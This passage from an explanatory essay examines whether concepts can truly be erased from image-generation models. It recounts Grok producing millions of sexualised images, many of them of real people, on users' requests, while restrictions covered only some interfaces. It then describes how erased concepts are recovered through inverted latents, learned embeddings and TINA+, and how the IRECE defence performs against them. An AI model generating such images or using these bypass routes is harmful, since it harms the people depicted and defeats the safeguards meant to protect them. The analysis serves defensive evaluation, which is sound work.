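The account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. Many users had asked it to alter photographs of real people.

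X first restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still make pictures in the separate app without a subscription. The following week, X announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, according to the German broadcaster DW. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo found that the Grok website still accepted such a request. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues confirmed that the restrictions didn't extend to the app or the website.

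Part of this gap may have been deliberate, since the app and website let users make sexual content in private. But restricting one interface does little to protect someone whose photograph a stranger wants to alter. A detector behind all the interfaces would have covered them all. The episode shows that a company can restrict one entry point and leave others open, but it doesn't show what Grok's image model has learned.

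Regulators also had to decide where the system began and ended. In February, the British regulator Ofcom said it was investigating X but not xAI, which provides the standalone service. The law Ofcom enforces doesn't generally cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. An assessment that leaves out an interface can't establish complete mediation.

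### Adding a check for one more route

Researchers usually respond to a new route by adding a defence against it. After finding that inverted latents brought back erased concepts, Weng and colleagues added a module called IRECE, which damages the part of the latent where the concept seems to be forming.

IRECE steps in after 10 of the 50 denoising steps. It feeds the current latent and the concept's name, such as "airplane", to a denoiser and records how strongly each position in the picture attends to the name. These attention maps come from layers that work at different resolutions, so the program enlarges them to a common size and adds them up. Positions where the total exceeds a threshold form a mask $M$, and fresh noise $\xi$ replaces the latent there:

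$$z_t^* = (1-M)\odot z_t + M\odot\xi.$$

The erased model then completes the remaining steps. Much of the surrounding picture survives, and the model fills the gap with background or something else. In example pictures, airplanes and ships mostly vanished, while other things replaced cats and dogs.

The table shows how often the concept appeared when the prompt was empty, with starting latents computed with either the erased model or the unedited one.

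| Method | Erased model's latents, before | With IRECE | Unedited model's latents, before | With IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.4% | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |

These are large reductions for a module that needs no training. With ESD, the rate came close to the 26.5% seen when the prompt named the concept. But the concept still appeared in more than half of the UCE pictures, and the reductions varied widely between classes. For ESD with its own latents, IRECE reduced the rate for trucks from 90.7% to 9.3%, but for automobiles only from 98.0% to 62.7%. IRECE also helped less when the prompt named the concept. The average for ESD then fell by only about 12 percentage points, and deer appeared slightly more often.

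Adding the noise too early disrupts the whole picture, while adding it too late leaves too few steps to replace the concept. A low threshold may remove neighbouring objects, and a high one may leave parts of the airplane behind.

IRECE works in the sampler, which is closer to the output than a text filter, and learned embeddings also have to pass through the sampler. But Weng and colleagues tested IRECE only on inverted latents, and it would probably do less against embeddings. A learned embedding can make an erased model draw an airplane from pure noise, so if IRECE puts fresh noise into part of the latent, the model may draw the airplane again. Inpainting could also cause a problem, because some programs reset the visible part of the picture at every step, which would undo any noise that IRECE had added there.

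The module also offers little protection for downloaded weights, because whoever runs the sampler can leave it out. Publishing the defence may even require publishing the unedited model, because Weng and colleagues' main description takes the attention maps from that model, although their algorithm uses the erased model's own maps in some tests. Users would then have the model that the erasure was supposed to replace.

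On a hosted service, IRECE could be a useful extra layer before an output detector, but it can't establish that the service has covered every route. Anderson warned that if designers don't build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Retrofitting security is hard for a trained image model because its developers design it to use almost any information they give it.

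### Why passing every known test isn't proof

Testing can't prove that no input produces a church, because there is always another input to try. Anderson made the same objection to "tiger teams", groups of experts that organisations asked to break into their computers. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but failed attacks "provide no basis for asserting that a system is secure". The result also depends heavily on the team's skill, much as success with textual inversion depends on the search.

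Running more tests through one route limits the estimated success rate only for that route. If 1,000 attempts produce no churches, the true success rate is probably below 0.3% for inputs chosen in the same way, but it could be much higher for a different kind of input. Learned embeddings had low success rates against STEREO, for example, but TINA+ usually recovered churches from it.

Some narrower claims can be proved. A singular text matrix guarantees that particular keys and values never reach the denoiser. The operator of a hosted service can show by inspecting the code that every finished picture goes to the detector before it reaches a user. That code may be short enough to satisfy Anderson's third demand, even though the image model isn't.

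Verifying that the detector is right is harder than verifying that it always runs. Anderson's reference monitor gets a definite answer by looking up each request in a list, but no complete list of church pictures exists. A developer can prove that the check always runs, but can only measure how often it is right. These should be separate claims, because a poor detector makes mistakes even if it runs on every input.

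Some products could avoid this problem by using permission lists. A furniture shop that wants pictures of its sofas could let customers choose from a menu of sofas, colours and rooms, with no free text or uploads. The shop could then generate every combination in advance and check the results. This would meet the principle of granting access only on stated grounds, but it would rule out nearly everything that people want from a general image model.

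### What a developer could defensibly claim

To defend a claim that a concept has been erased from a general model, a developer would need to state what access to the model the claim assumes, which routes to the concept they tested, what controls the tests used, and how much training it would take to teach the model the concept again.

Published results supply much of what this statement would need for STEREO on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The statement could assume a user who has the weights but doesn't change them. It would list average attack success rates of 6.3% for learned embeddings and 21.2% for pictures that the original model began, and 78% for TINA+ on churches. None of these tests had a control model trained on everything except churches, and the statement would need to include that limitation. The entry for how much training it takes to relearn the concept would have to stay blank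 until someone compared STEREO with such a control model.

A statement like this is more useful than "STEREO removes churches". The operator of a website that lets users upload embeddings but not pictures could reasonably choose STEREO based on these figures. The operator of an image editor would see from the 78% that the service also needs an output check. Someone planning to publish the weights would see that the entry most relevant to them was missing.

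The effort needed for relearning resembles what security engineers call the work factor, the effort needed to get around a protection compared with the attacker's resources. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* gives the example of a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that makes a million guesses per second needs less than half a second to try them all. A figure for relearning effort likewise means little without details of the attacker's hardware, training pictures and skill.

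Even a careful measurement of the effort needed to bypass a block gives only an upper limit, because a user may find an easier route than retraining. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the time needed to find an unknown flaw is very difficult to estimate. For churches, the effort is low whatever the developer does to one model, since anyone can download another model that draws them.
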